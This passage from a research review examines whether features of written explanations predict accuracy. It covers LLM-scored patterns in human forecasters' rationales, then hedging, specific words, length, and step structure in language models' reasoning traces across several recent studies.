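Asking about one pattern at a time made a much bigger difference. On a sample of 500 rationales, 59.6% of GPT-4o's scores and 75.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's stayed the same. One pattern, Forecaster Error, is a mistake in turning the argument into a probability, such as calling an event unlikely and then giving it a high number. GPT-4o found this error in fewer than 1% of rationales when it scored all the patterns together, but reported clear evidence of it in 473 of the 500 when it scored that pattern alone.

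It is hard to believe that 95% of forecasters made this mistake, so the joint scores are surely closer to the truth. The researchers suggest that a model distinguishes the patterns better when it scores them together. If so, an EQM score depends partly on which other patterns are on the list, and anyone who shortens the list or adds patterns for a new subject would need to validate the scores again.

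### Text compared with a track record

An employer could also choose forecasters by their accuracy in the previous season. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* compares this approach with EQM, fitting the EQM weights on one season and testing them on the next. The table shows average correlations with accuracy over three pairs of seasons.

| Indicator | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
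|---|---|---|
| EQM score | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Average size of updates | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Older text methods | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The figures for updates are absolute values, because people who made smaller changes to their forecasts were more accurate. Past accuracy was clearly the best way to identify good forecasters. The EQM score was slightly better than past accuracy for judging a single forecast, perhaps because, unlike a track record, it can differ between two forecasts by the same person.

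Some of the 0.55 correlation may also come from how active the forecasters were, rather than from their text. In this comparison, the researchers multiplied each forecaster's accuracy by the share of questions that person had answered, and their model for forecasters included the number of questions as a predictor.

EQMs have the advantage of not requiring a track record, a separate aptitude test or a series of updates. An organisation that already has last year's results would do better to start with those.

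### What human readers reward

In the tournament's final season, the organisers showed some of the rationales to other forecasters who had made forecasts on the same questions. These forecasters rated each rationale's usefulness from 1 to 5, using a checklist from the project's training that included comparison classes, other perspectives and unlikely events that could upset the forecast. Across 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings, the average rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for EQMs.

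The raters' scores rose with length, with a correlation of 0.62 between their ratings and the square root of word count. The square root allows for the fact that fifty extra words make more difference to a short text than to a long one. But this measure had a correlation of −0.03 with the accuracy of these forecasts, and almost exactly zero in the full set of 55,463. Raters also gave a lot of credit for facts and very little weight to extreme confidence, although extreme confidence was one of the best signs of a poor forecast.

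Forecasters who write longer rationales tend to be somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.24 between accuracy and rationale length. But this is a pattern across forecasters, and length hardly helps a reader judge which of two individual forecasts is better.

The comparison was unfair to the raters in two ways. They couldn't see the forecaster's probability, so they couldn't judge whether it fitted the argument, and that fit is the pattern with the largest weight in the EQM model. They were also rating usefulness rather than accuracy. A long list of relevant facts can help a reader make a better forecast even if its author drew the wrong conclusion from them.

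The raters also disagreed with one another a good deal. Among pairs who had scored at least 100 of the same rationales, the average kappa was 0.24.

### Questions from 2025

GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of the events of 2011 to 2015. If it included the fact that the six-party talks didn't resume, GPT-4o might have been biased towards a sceptical rationale. To rule this out, the researchers used a newer study of team forecasting, whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it couldn't have included the answers.

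Participants in this study estimated quantities by stating a median and a range, instead of giving probabilities for yes-or-no questions. The researchers ranked each forecast against others on the same question. Five of the pattern descriptions needed small changes to fit this format, but the weights, fitted only to the older tournament, stayed the same.

| Correlation with accuracy | EQMs | Human ratings |
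|---|---|---|
| Older tournament, single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Older tournament, forecasters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2025 questions, single forecasts | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 2025 questions, forecasters | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The EQM correlations for 2025 are close to the 0.19 and 0.51 in the main analysis, so memory can't explain most of the original result. The 42,809 rationales covered only 24 questions, so they give limited support for claims about new subjects.

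This time the human raters did better than EQMs on single forecasts, by a small but statistically significant margin. Their ratings still correlated with length, at 0.53. But they were asked a different question, how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecast, and no longer had the checklist. The participants, subjects and forecast format had also changed, so it isn't clear what helped the raters. The older tournament alone doesn't show that people can't recognise an accurate forecast from its rationale.

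EQMs did better for forecasters in both data sets, although the difference wasn't statistically significant in the older one, which had only 141 people. The human and EQM scores for single forecasts in 2025 correlated at only 0.26. Since each predicted accuracy to some degree, combining them might well work better than using either alone.

### Weak rationales are easier to spot

The EQM score is better for finding bad forecasts than excellent ones. When the researchers sorted the 55,463 forecasts into nine equal groups by score, the lowest group did worse than the crowd by an average of 0.13 on the Brier scale, and the third-lowest by only 0.04. Accuracy differed little among the higher groups, rising by 0.01 across the middle three and 0.02 across the top three.

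The accuracy measure could produce some of this pattern. Suppose the crowd says 10% and the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who said 0% beats the crowd by only 0.01, while one who said 90% loses to it by 0.80. The scores of bad forecasts can therefore vary much more than those of good ones.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared in the 2025 data, where the researchers measured accuracy by rank, from 0 for the least accurate forecast to 1 for the most accurate. The average rank rose by 0.07 across the lowest three groups, but only by about 0.01 across the middle three and another 0.01 or so across the top three. The human ratings kept rising with accuracy on those questions, by 0.03 in both the middle and top groups.

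A likely reason is that readers can see some faults in the text, such as an argument that ignores the deadline, rests on a hunch or contradicts its own probability. When a rationale has none of these faults, the forecast's accuracy depends more on whether the facts are right and how well the forecaster weighed them, and the pattern scores contain little information about either. EQMs are therefore better for deciding which forecasts to recheck than for picking the most accurate one.

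### From correlation to better forecasts

These correlations don't show that writing in a particular way makes anyone more accurate. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* comes closest to a causal test when it compares 214 newcomers who were given probability training with 199 who weren't. The Good Judgment Project had assigned the training at random. Training significantly increased the scores for five patterns, including Statistical Reasoning and Fact Based, even after controlling for length. These patterns match what the course taught, which is some evidence that EQMs detect real changes in how people explain their forecasts.

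But the trained group was hardly more accurate, with an average standardised score of −0.12 against −0.13. The groups were too small to rule out a benefit of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, and the larger analysis by Karvetski and colleagues found a benefit from training. Even so, these newcomers' rationales improved on patterns associated with accuracy, while their forecasts did not detectably improve.

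Researchers also know little about how the arguments in a rationale fit together. A forecaster could earn credit for mentioning a base rate, a deadline and an opposing view without using any of them to reach the probability. *FORECAST2023* (2024) introduces a collection of forecast rationales with detailed annotations of their argument structure. Researchers could use it to test whether the connections between claims predict accuracy better than the presence of particular patterns does.

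All of this evidence comes from forecasting, and almost all of it from geopolitics and economics. A medical recommendation or a mathematical proof may fail in ways that none of the sixty patterns describes. The forecasters were also human, and many wrote only a sentence or two. Some of the weakest rationales probably scored badly because the forecasters made little effort. A language model can easily write several hundred fluent words that mention base rates and opposing views, even when its answer is wrong. If low effort accounts for much of what EQMs detect in human forecasts, EQMs may be considerably less informative about a model's forecasts.

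## Do hedging, length and word choice in a model's trace predict its errors?

Even when a model can write fluently about a wrong answer, its trace may contain hedges, false starts and remarks such as "I'm stuck". In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features predict errors. They chose DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet because both models' full traces were available.

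The models answered two sets of questions. Omni-MATH has 4,428 mathematics problems, of which DeepSeek-R1 solved 72.5% and Claude 69.1%. Humanity's Last Exam covers many academic subjects and is much harder. The researchers used 2,088 of its questions, leaving out those with images or multiple-choice answers, and each model got about 9% right.

Both models also had to state their confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error was 78 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 85 for Claude, so a trace feature wouldn't have to be very good to improve on stated confidence.

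### How often the models hedged

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues drew up a list of 42 hedges, which fall into roughly five groups:

| Group | Expressions |
|---|---|
| Possibility | arguably, could, likely, may, might, perhaps, possibly, presumably, probably, unlikely |
| Appearance | appears, seems, suggests, and phrases such as "it is possible that" |
| Frequency | generally, often, sometimes, tends, usually |
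| Degree | almost, basically, essentially, fairly, mainly, mostly, nearly, partially, primarily, quite, rather, reasonably, relatively, somewhat, virtually, "in part", "to some extent" |
| Other verbs | should, would |

A trace's hedging rate is the share of its sentences that contain at least one term from a list of hedges. The list is broad enough that "We should divide both sides by 3" counts as hedged, though it expresses no doubt.

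The median hedging rate was about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, so the models hedged more where they failed more. Within each benchmark, traces with more hedging were also less likely to be right, but the correlations were small:

| Model and benchmark | Correlation of hedging rate with accuracy | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | −0.24 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Omni-MATH | −0.14 | 0.59 |
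| DeepSeek-R1, Humanity's Last Exam | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Humanity's Last Exam | −0.04 | 0.54 |

The last correlation isn't statistically significant. The AUROC column is a conversion that assumes hedging rates follow a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers. If $p$ is the share of right answers and $d$ is the gap in hedging between right and wrong answers, in standard deviations, then

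$$d=\frac{|r|}{\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,p(1-p)}},\qquad \text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The conversion is useful because a correlation shrinks when nearly all the answers are wrong, even if the gap in hedging between right and wrong answers stays the same. DeepSeek-R1's correlation would have dropped from −0.24 to −0.16 on Humanity's Last Exam for this reason alone. Hedging did predict errors less well there, but the raw correlations exaggerate how much less.

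### Words that go with errors

Individual words predicted errors better than the hedging rate did. For every word that appeared in at least 300 traces for each model and benchmark, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues divided the accuracy of the traces containing it by the average accuracy. A ratio of 1 means that traces containing the word are as accurate as the average.

| Word | DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | Claude, Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-R1, Last Exam | Claude, Last Exam |
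|---|---|---|---|---|
| complexity | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| guess | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| stuck | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| hard | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| probably | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| could | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| an | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When DeepSeek-R1 used the word "guess" on an Omni-MATH problem, its accuracy was about 30% instead of 72.5%. The values for Humanity's Last Exam are much less certain because few answers were right. For "stuck" in Claude's traces, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 1.13.

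The four words in the table that best predict errors aren't on the hedge list, while "could", which is on it, predicts them only weakly. The hedging rate may have done so poorly because it counts every "could" and "mostly" but doesn't count admissions of guesswork.

Some words associated with errors probably reflect the length of the trace or the topic of the problem rather than doubt. A long trace is more likely to contain "an", and long traces on Omni-MATH were more often wrong. "Combination" and "position" were also associated with errors. They are common in discrete mathematics, where the two models solved 58% and 55% of the problems, compared with 78% and 76% in algebra.

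No word reliably marked success. Only "so" was associated with higher accuracy in all four cases, and the researchers attributed that to chance. Words such as "therefore" and "equation" had high averages, but mostly because the models did a little better on the mathematical questions in Humanity's Last Exam than on the others. A likely reason for the asymmetry is that a model can misread a question and still produce a smooth derivation, so a trace without signs of trouble is weak evidence that the answer is right.

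The researchers then tried a simple filter that marks an answer as wrong if its trace contains any of the five worst words. On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the filter was correct 65% of the time for Omni-MATH and 61% for Humanity's Last Exam. A small neural network using 25 words was correct 68% and 61% of the time. When they trained the network on one benchmark and tested it on the other, it was correct about 62% of the time in both directions. This test wasn't fully independent, because they had picked the words using both benchmarks.

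Verdicts based on the models' stated confidence were correct only 51% of the time, but the comparison was unfair. The researchers randomly marked each answer right or wrong according to its stated confidence, so an answer with 90% confidence had a 90% chance of being marked right. Because the models were nearly always confident, this method marked only one of the 140 answers from Humanity's Last Exam as wrong. Ranking the answers by confidence and flagging the lowest would have been a better test.

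The filter's value also depends on how often the model is right before filtering. On Omni-MATH, discarding the flagged answers would raise accuracy from about 71% to 81%, but would also remove 31% of the right answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, it would raise accuracy from 9% to only about 14%.

### Length and tone

On Omni-MATH, accuracy fell by 3 percentage points for every additional 1,000 words in Claude's traces and by 6.2 points in DeepSeek-R1's. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy showed no clear pattern with trace length. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues conclude that length predicts errors only on questions of intermediate difficulty, which a model can often but not always solve.

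That may be right, but a floor effect could also explain much of the result. Accuracy that starts at 9% can't keep falling by 6 points per 1,000 words, because it would reach zero before 1,500 words. If accuracy fell in the same proportion as on Omni-MATH, it would drop by less than 1 point per 1,000 words, which would be hard to detect with fewer than 200 right answers per model.

Humanity's Last Exam is also no longer so hard for the best models. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on it with tools, close to what the older models scored on Omni-MATH. If the intermediate-difficulty explanation is correct, length should now predict Fable 5.2's errors on Humanity's Last Exam, even though it did not predict errors there in 2025. The 2025 result came from models that were almost always wrong, so it would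 be a mistake to treat it as a permanent property of the questions.

The study also measured tone by having OpenAI's o3-mini rate the most positive and most negative emotion in each trace from −1 to 1 and note which came first. On Omni-MATH, accuracy was highest when the tone was steady or rose slightly, by about 0.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy didn't vary with tone. Claude's traces tended to become more cheerful and DeepSeek-R1's slightly gloomier, yet the two models were similarly accurate, so tone probably reflects the model's style in part. Adding tone and hedging rate to the 25 words didn't significantly improve the neural network's predictions, and adding length made them worse.

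### Hard questions or bad attempts?

All of these results compare answers to different questions, so differences in difficulty could explain them, as Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing many attempts at the same question rules out this explanation.

In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 attempts per problem from two small models on competition mathematics. Among attempts at the same problem, longer ones were less accurate, so problem difficulty can't fully explain the link between length and accuracy. The graphs show this pattern clearly, but the paper gives no coefficient to compare with the 3 to 6 points on Omni-MATH.

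In one example, the problem is to count the positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. A short attempt uses the fact that each must be the square of a multiple of 5, gets eight, and stops. A longer attempt also gets eight, but then tries to check the result by listing every square up to 45², drops the divisibility condition, and answers 44.

In most failures, however, the model went wrong early. The researchers cut off wrong attempts after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the text and had the model continue from there. For most of these attempts, continuing from just the first 20% was substantially less likely to succeed than starting afresh. On this account, the error causes the extra length rather than the reverse, because the trace grows as the model tries to fix its mistake.

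Training can remove the link between a trace's length and its errors. *Re²* trained models mainly to abandon a bad attempt and start again, which they had rarely done before. Afterwards, right and wrong traces were similar in length. A rule such as "distrust long traces" might therefore work for one version of a model and fail for the next.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, applied the same kind of comparison to more models and tasks, including science questions and programming. They collected 100 attempts per question from each reasoning model, meaning a model trained to write a long trace before answering. They measured how much its right and wrong attempts differed in length on each question, then averaged these differences, leaving out questions it always got right or always got wrong. Wrong attempts were longer, especially on harder problems. Models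 without this training showed no consistent difference, apart from one small model on one mathematics test.

For two of the reasoning models, the researchers also counted hedges, such as "perhaps" and "might", and what they called thinking markers, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Relative to length, both were more frequent in wrong attempts than in correct attempts at the same question. This is better evidence than the Omni-MATH correlations that hedging reflects the quality of an attempt as well as the difficulty of the question.

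A simple classifier using these markers got F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.86 for the two models. F1 combines the share of attempts the classifier calls right that are right with the share of all right attempts it identifies. The scores are hard to interpret because F1 rises with the share of right answers. If 76% of a model's attempts were right, calling every attempt right would also score 0.86. The data also pooled attempts at different questions, so the classifier could have improved its score by recognising hard questions.

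### "Wait" and "therefore"

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured the probability a model gave such markers at the start of each new paragraph, rather than counting how often they appeared. Traces often change direction at these points. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the probability of "Wait" averaged 15.4% in right traces and 25.8% in wrong ones. "Therefore" showed the opposite pattern, averaging 4.1% in right traces and 1.6% in wrong ones. In another model, QwQ-32B, "Alternatively" averaged 7.8% in right traces and 17.8% in wrong ones.

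These figures pool three sets of mathematics and science questions, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the gaps. The pattern for "therefore" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model usually writes the word when it has reached a conclusion, and traces that never reach one are less likely to contain it.

The words that predicted whether an answer was right were much the same in models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with the same training, but differed between models with different training. Paragraphs beginning with "The" were associated with right answers in the DeepSeek-trained model and with wrong ones in QwQ-32B, although both started from the same base model. A word list that works for one family of models may therefore need checking on another.

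Hwang and colleagues then prevented the models from using certain words and measured the effect on average accuracy:

| Model | No words blocked | Words linked to errors blocked | Words linked to success blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-trained 32B | 81.0% | 77.3% | 80.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 73.2% |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2% | 71.2% | 74.9% |

In the first two models, blocking "wait" and similar words reduced accuracy, even though these words are more common in wrong traces. These models tend to write "wait" when an attempt is going badly, and this sometimes helps them recover. The third model had only about 1,000 example traces to learn from, so it may have picked up these words without learning when they help.

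A count of "wait" also combines two uses. The researchers interrupted traces at many points and measured how likely the model was to answer correctly if it had to stop there. In successful traces, this probability often jumped suddenly. A "wait" before the jump usually introduced a new idea or a correction, while one after it usually introduced a check of an answer the model had already found. Only the first kind suggests the model is having difficulty.

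As a practical test, Hwang and colleagues had every model attempt each of 30 competition problems 32 times. They discarded the 20% of attempts with the worst balance of success-linked and error-linked words, then chose answers by a vote among the rest. With QwQ-32B, this solved two more problems than a vote among all attempts did. It solved one more with s1.1-32B and no more with the DeepSeek-trained model.

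### Explanations of a label

Models also write short rationales for decisions that involve no calculation. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, label what teachers said in mathematics lessons as "talk moves", such as restating a student's answer or pressing for reasoning. The models briefly explained each label, and the researchers compared 30,300 labels with those of trained educators.

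They used the dictionary program LIWC to count four kinds of words in the explanations:

| Kind of word | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | because, therefore | More common with correct labels |
| Tentative | might, could | More common with wrong labels |
| Self-reflective | think, realize | More common with wrong labels |
| Contrasting | but, however | No significant difference |

The difference in causal words is statistically significant but of little use for judging a single explanation. Explanations averaged 0.18 causal words per 100 words when the label was correct and 0.12 when it was wrong. At about 20 words per explanation, that is roughly one causal word in every 28 explanations compared with one in every 42.

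Tentative words may not reflect the model's uncertainty either. Ahtisham and colleagues give an example in which the model explained a wrong label by writing that the teacher was clarifying "that the measurement might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". They take "might" as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but the word is part of the idea the teacher was discussing, and the explanation contains no doubt about the label. The same sentence contains "because", which is supposed to be a good sign.

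Contrasting words such as "but" and "however" didn't help separate good judgments from bad ones here. This is relevant to integrative complexity because AutoIC and similar programs treat these words as evidence that a writer has distinguished two perspectives. However, nobody scored whether the explanations actually weighed one interpretation against another, so the result applies only to the words.

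A classifier using the full vocabulary of the explanations predicted whether a label was correct with 81% accuracy. This is much better than guessing, since the published precision and recall imply that about 54% of the labels were correct. Some of that success probably comes from recognising which labels are usually wrong. With a separate classifier for each talk move, F1 was 0.86 for pressing for accuracy but only 0.48 for pressing for reasoning. The words that predicted a correct label also differed by move, such as "verbatim" for restating and "classmate" for getting students to respond to each other.

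Correct explanations were generally shorter, as correct traces tend to be. The exception was getting students to respond to each other's ideas, where a correct explanation needs more words because it has to describe a teacher and two students.

### Most wrong answers carry no warning

Many users read only a model's final answer. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording of that answer warns them of errors. Five open-weight models each answered 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

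Models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, and this difference remained after controlling for differences between questions and between models. But hedging was a poor predictor of whether an individual answer was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones.

The incomplete questions are a stricter test, because answering one requires guessing who or what it is about. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% on the complete questions. Yet they hedged 27% of these wrong answers, not significantly more than the 22% of wrong answers they hedged on complete questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed.

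How well hedging predicts a model's errors depends partly on what counts as a hedge. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but put "likely" in the same category as a plain statement. The two raters initially agreed only moderately on this scale, with a kappa of 0.50. After rereading the definitions, they rescored every item on the scale and agreed perfectly.

These results don't establish whether models express doubt in their traces but omit it from their answers. The AUROC of 0.56 is within the range of 0.54 to 0.65 estimated above for hedging in traces, and a three-level scale produces many ties, which pull the AUROC towards 0.5. The models and questions were also different, and Sadi and colleagues had turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting. To test whether doubt is lost between trace and answer, researchers would need to code both from the same attempt.

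### Why hedging can be a good sign in human forecasts

The evidence leans the other way for human forecasters. The better ones hedged more in some studies, although the correlation between tentative words and accuracy was close to zero in the largest. One reason for the difference from models is that the tasks differ. If a treaty has a 60% chance of approval, "it might pass" describes the situation well, and a forecaster who says 60% has judged the chance correctly even if the treaty fails. The Brier score also then penalises a cautious forecast of approval less than a confident one.

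A mathematics problem has a definite answer, so a hedge in the trace expresses uncertainty about the model's own work, and "probably 77" earns the same credit as "77". "Might" often means that the model hasn't checked a step or has nothing better to try, so it makes sense that the word is associated with errors.

Another difference is that studies of forecasters usually compare people, while studies of traces usually compare one model's traces with each other. Researchers who study forecasters usually average each person's writing and test whether people who hedge more are more accurate. A person's average may reflect a general habit of considering how a forecast could fail. One model's traces all share the same general habits, so they differ in when the model hedges.

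Hedged answers can be wrong more often even if the models that hedge more make fewer errors. The results of Sadi and colleagues faintly suggest this. Across their whole data set, a hedged answer was more likely to be wrong. But of their five models, the two that hedged the largest share of their wrong answers, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Next, had the lowest error rates on complete questions, at 39% and 35%, compared with 40% to 42% for the others. Five models with such similar error rates can't establish a pattern, but the same comparison across fifty models could.

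Comparing traces from one model is most like comparing forecasts by one person. In the small study of 19 financial analysts, each analyst's more accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements, the same pattern as in the models. So the reversal may have less to do with differences between humans and machines than with whether researchers compare different individuals or several pieces of work by the same one.

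A scorer that learned from mathematics traces to subtract points for "might" could penalise a model for accurately describing an uncertain event. Before using the scorer on a model's forecasts, someone would have to test whether hedging predicts errors in forecasts too.

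## Does the order and type of reasoning steps say more than the words?

"Wait" can introduce a new idea or a final check, and counting words doesn't distinguish the two. Researchers therefore split a trace into steps, label what each step does, and test whether the order of the steps or the links between them predict a correct answer.

### Cutting a trace into steps

The finest scheme labels every sentence. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, adapted it from Alan Schoenfeld, who studied videotapes of students and mathematicians thinking aloud in the 1980s. Schoenfeld divided their work into "episodes" according to what the solver was doing. The version for models has eight:

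| Episode | What the sentence does |
|---|---|
| Read | Restates the question |
| Analyze | Draws a definite inference without calculating |
| Plan | Commits to a next step |
| Implement | Calculates or carries out the plan |
| Explore | Suggests something tentatively ("Maybe we can try...") |
| Verify | Checks a step or result |
| Monitor | Pauses without adding content ("Hmm", "Wait") |
| Answer | States an answer to the problem |

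Fifteen models wrote 410,991 sentences while solving 100 Omni-MATH problems, too many to label by hand. People labelled the traces for nine of the problems. The paper puts these at 7,067 sentences, but its table of labelling errors adds up to 7,799. GPT-5 used the same guidebook, and its labels matched the human ones on 86% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.83. They matched for 97% of the sentences people had labelled Answer and 95% of those labelled Implement, but only 73% for Analyze and 72% for Monitor.

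These errors matter more for transitions because each transition depends on two labels. If errors are independent, GPT-5 would correctly label only about 66% of moves from Explore to Monitor.

Other researchers use larger units. Feng and colleagues cut traces at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", then had a language model label each chunk as progress or review. Its labels matched human labels 90% of the time. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cut traces at words such as "therefore" and "however". A language model then judged whether the later step in every pair followed from the earlier one, repeated it, commented on it or used it as background. For one model's traces, the cuts matched GPT-5 Mini's 91.5% of the time, but both methods are automatic, so this doesn't show that a person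 would cut in the same places.

Cutting traces at particular words also makes the structure depend partly on the wording. A model that often writes "wait" will have its traces cut into more chunks than a model that reasons the same way but writes "wait" less often.

### Which transitions go with correct answers?

Li, Fan and colleagues took 500 traces from five open models and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was right. Its inputs were the length of the trace, the share of text in each episode, and the number of times each of the 64 possible transitions occurred. Like the EQM study, it used a LASSO penalty to remove weak predictors. These are some of the largest coefficients:

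| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Explore → Monitor | +0.41 |
| Explore → Analyze | +0.31 |
| Monitor → Analyze | +0.28 |
| Analyze → Monitor | −0.26 |
| Explore → Answer | −0.41 |
| Explore → Verify | −0.45 |
| Share of text spent on Explore | −0.54 |

With the other features held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in moves from Explore to Monitor multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.5. In this statistical model, a "hmm" therefore goes with higher odds of a right answer when it follows a tentative idea and lower odds when it follows a definite inference, a difference that counting "hmm"s would miss. Li, Fan and colleagues suggest that in successful attempts the reasoning model stops to reconsider a guess, while in unsuccessful ones it goes straight on to check the guess or answer.

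That is plausible, but the regression is weak evidence for it. It compares answers to different questions, so question difficulty may explain some of the coefficients, and the paper doesn't report how well the regression predicts new traces. The features also overlap, since every move from Explore to Monitor requires an Explore sentence, so part of the +0.41 may only offset the −0.54. A trace full of guesses, each followed by a "hmm", could still be more likely than average to be wrong.

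The overall mix of episodes is a poor guide to a model's ability. DeepSeek-R1's text is 31% Analyze, 36% Implement, 9% Explore and 10% Verify. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, learned a similar mix of 27%, 34%, 13% and 11%, but it is much less accurate. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 got 84% of a large set of text problems right and the small model got 36%.

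The mix of reasoning steps also depends on the question. Checking made up 11% of Qwen3-32B's text on competition problems, but 56% on grade-school problems. A trace may therefore contain a lot of checking because the problem was easy.

### Twenty-eight elements in people and models

Li, Kargupta and colleagues drew up a broader list of 28 elements from cognitive science, in four groups. Two groups cover properties of valid reasoning, such as logical coherence, and control over one's own thinking, such as judging whether an approach is working. The other two cover ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause and effect, and operations, such as backtracking. GPT-4.1 scored each element 0 if absent from a trace, 1 if partly present and 2 if present, and marked where it appeared. The researchers developed the model's instructions with two human annotators, but the agreement they report, an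 intraclass correlation of 0.593, is for labelling research papers rather than traces.

The researchers wrote 30 problems for people and models to solve. Ten were story problems, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were case analyses with no single right answer. In one of these cases, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts but is warm in person. They recorded 236 people thinking aloud, which gave 1,346 usable traces, and collected one trace per problem from each of 15 models, 450 in all.

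After adjusting for length, twelve elements were significantly more present in correct traces from both people and models. Li, Kargupta and colleagues single out the four in the first rows below as leading this group. The other rows show where people and models differ, or where an element is associated with errors.

| Element | Meaning | Correct minus incorrect, people | Correct minus incorrect, models |
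|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining | Reasoning from known facts towards the goal | +0.86 | +0.54 |
| Compositionality | Building complex ideas from simple ones | +0.63 | +0.50 |
| Selective attention | Focusing on relevant details | +0.51 | +0.59 |
| Decomposition and integration | Splitting a problem and combining the partial solutions | +0.45 | +0.49 |
| Logical coherence | Staying consistent | +0.79 | +0.17 |
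| Verification | Checking individual steps | +0.24 | +0.58 |
| Self-awareness | Assessing one's own knowledge and ability | −0.06 | +0.33 |
| Network organization | Linking concepts through several kinds of relation | −0.13 | −0.18 |

The most important difference between people and models for anyone reading a trace is in logical coherence. People's reasoning was often incoherent when they got a problem wrong, with coherence averaging 1.02, compared with 1.81 when they were right. Models were almost as coherent when they were wrong as when they were right, so a reader who relies on coherence will miss many of their errors. Verification was more informative in models, averaging 0.79 in correct traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones.

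People and models also responded differently to open-ended problems. From story problems to case analyses, the verification score fell by 0.76 in models and 0.16 in people. People kept track of their goals and limits slightly more on the case analyses, while models did so less. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models learned to check their work by training on problems with checkable answers. If so, a lack of checking could signal a problem in a mathematics trace but be normal in a forecast.

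These results are tentative for several reasons. The comparison of correct and incorrect traces pools the three problem types, and people used much less forward chaining on case analyses than on story problems. If they also got more story problems right, forward chaining would correlate with correct answers even if it made no difference on any one problem. GPT-4.1 both labelled the elements and graded the answers, so the same bias may have affected both. The published averages imply that only about 90 of the model traces were wrong, compared with 836 of the human ones, so the figures for models are less certain.

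The human traces were also spoken, and people tend not to mention steps they find routine. This may partly explain why 25 of the 28 elements appeared more often in the models' traces.

### Abandoned branches

A list of labels doesn't show which ideas the model followed up and which it dropped. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. They then calculated the failed-step fraction:

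$$\text{FSF}=\frac{\text{steps in abandoned branches}}{\text{all steps}}$$

A trace with 20 steps, five of them on an approach the model gave up, has an FSF of 0.25. The researchers compared 16 attempts at each question and found that correct attempts had a lower FSF in all ten models, on both mathematics and science. Length and the share of text spent on review were less consistently related to correctness. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more review was even associated with *higher* accuracy on mathematics.

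Feng and colleagues also used FSF to choose answers. They generated 64 attempts at each of 30 competition problems, and picking the attempt with the lowest FSF for each problem gave accuracy roughly 5 to 13 percentage points higher than picking at random. They call this causal evidence, but picking from finished attempts this way would also work if low FSF were only correlated with correct answers.

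"Failed" here means abandoned, not necessarily wrong. *ARBOR* (2026) tracks abandoned branches in puzzles such as the 24 Game, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. In 6.9% of cases, the abandoned branch contained the trace's own solution. A model can also follow a single wrong idea to the end, which gives a wrong answer with an FSF of zero.

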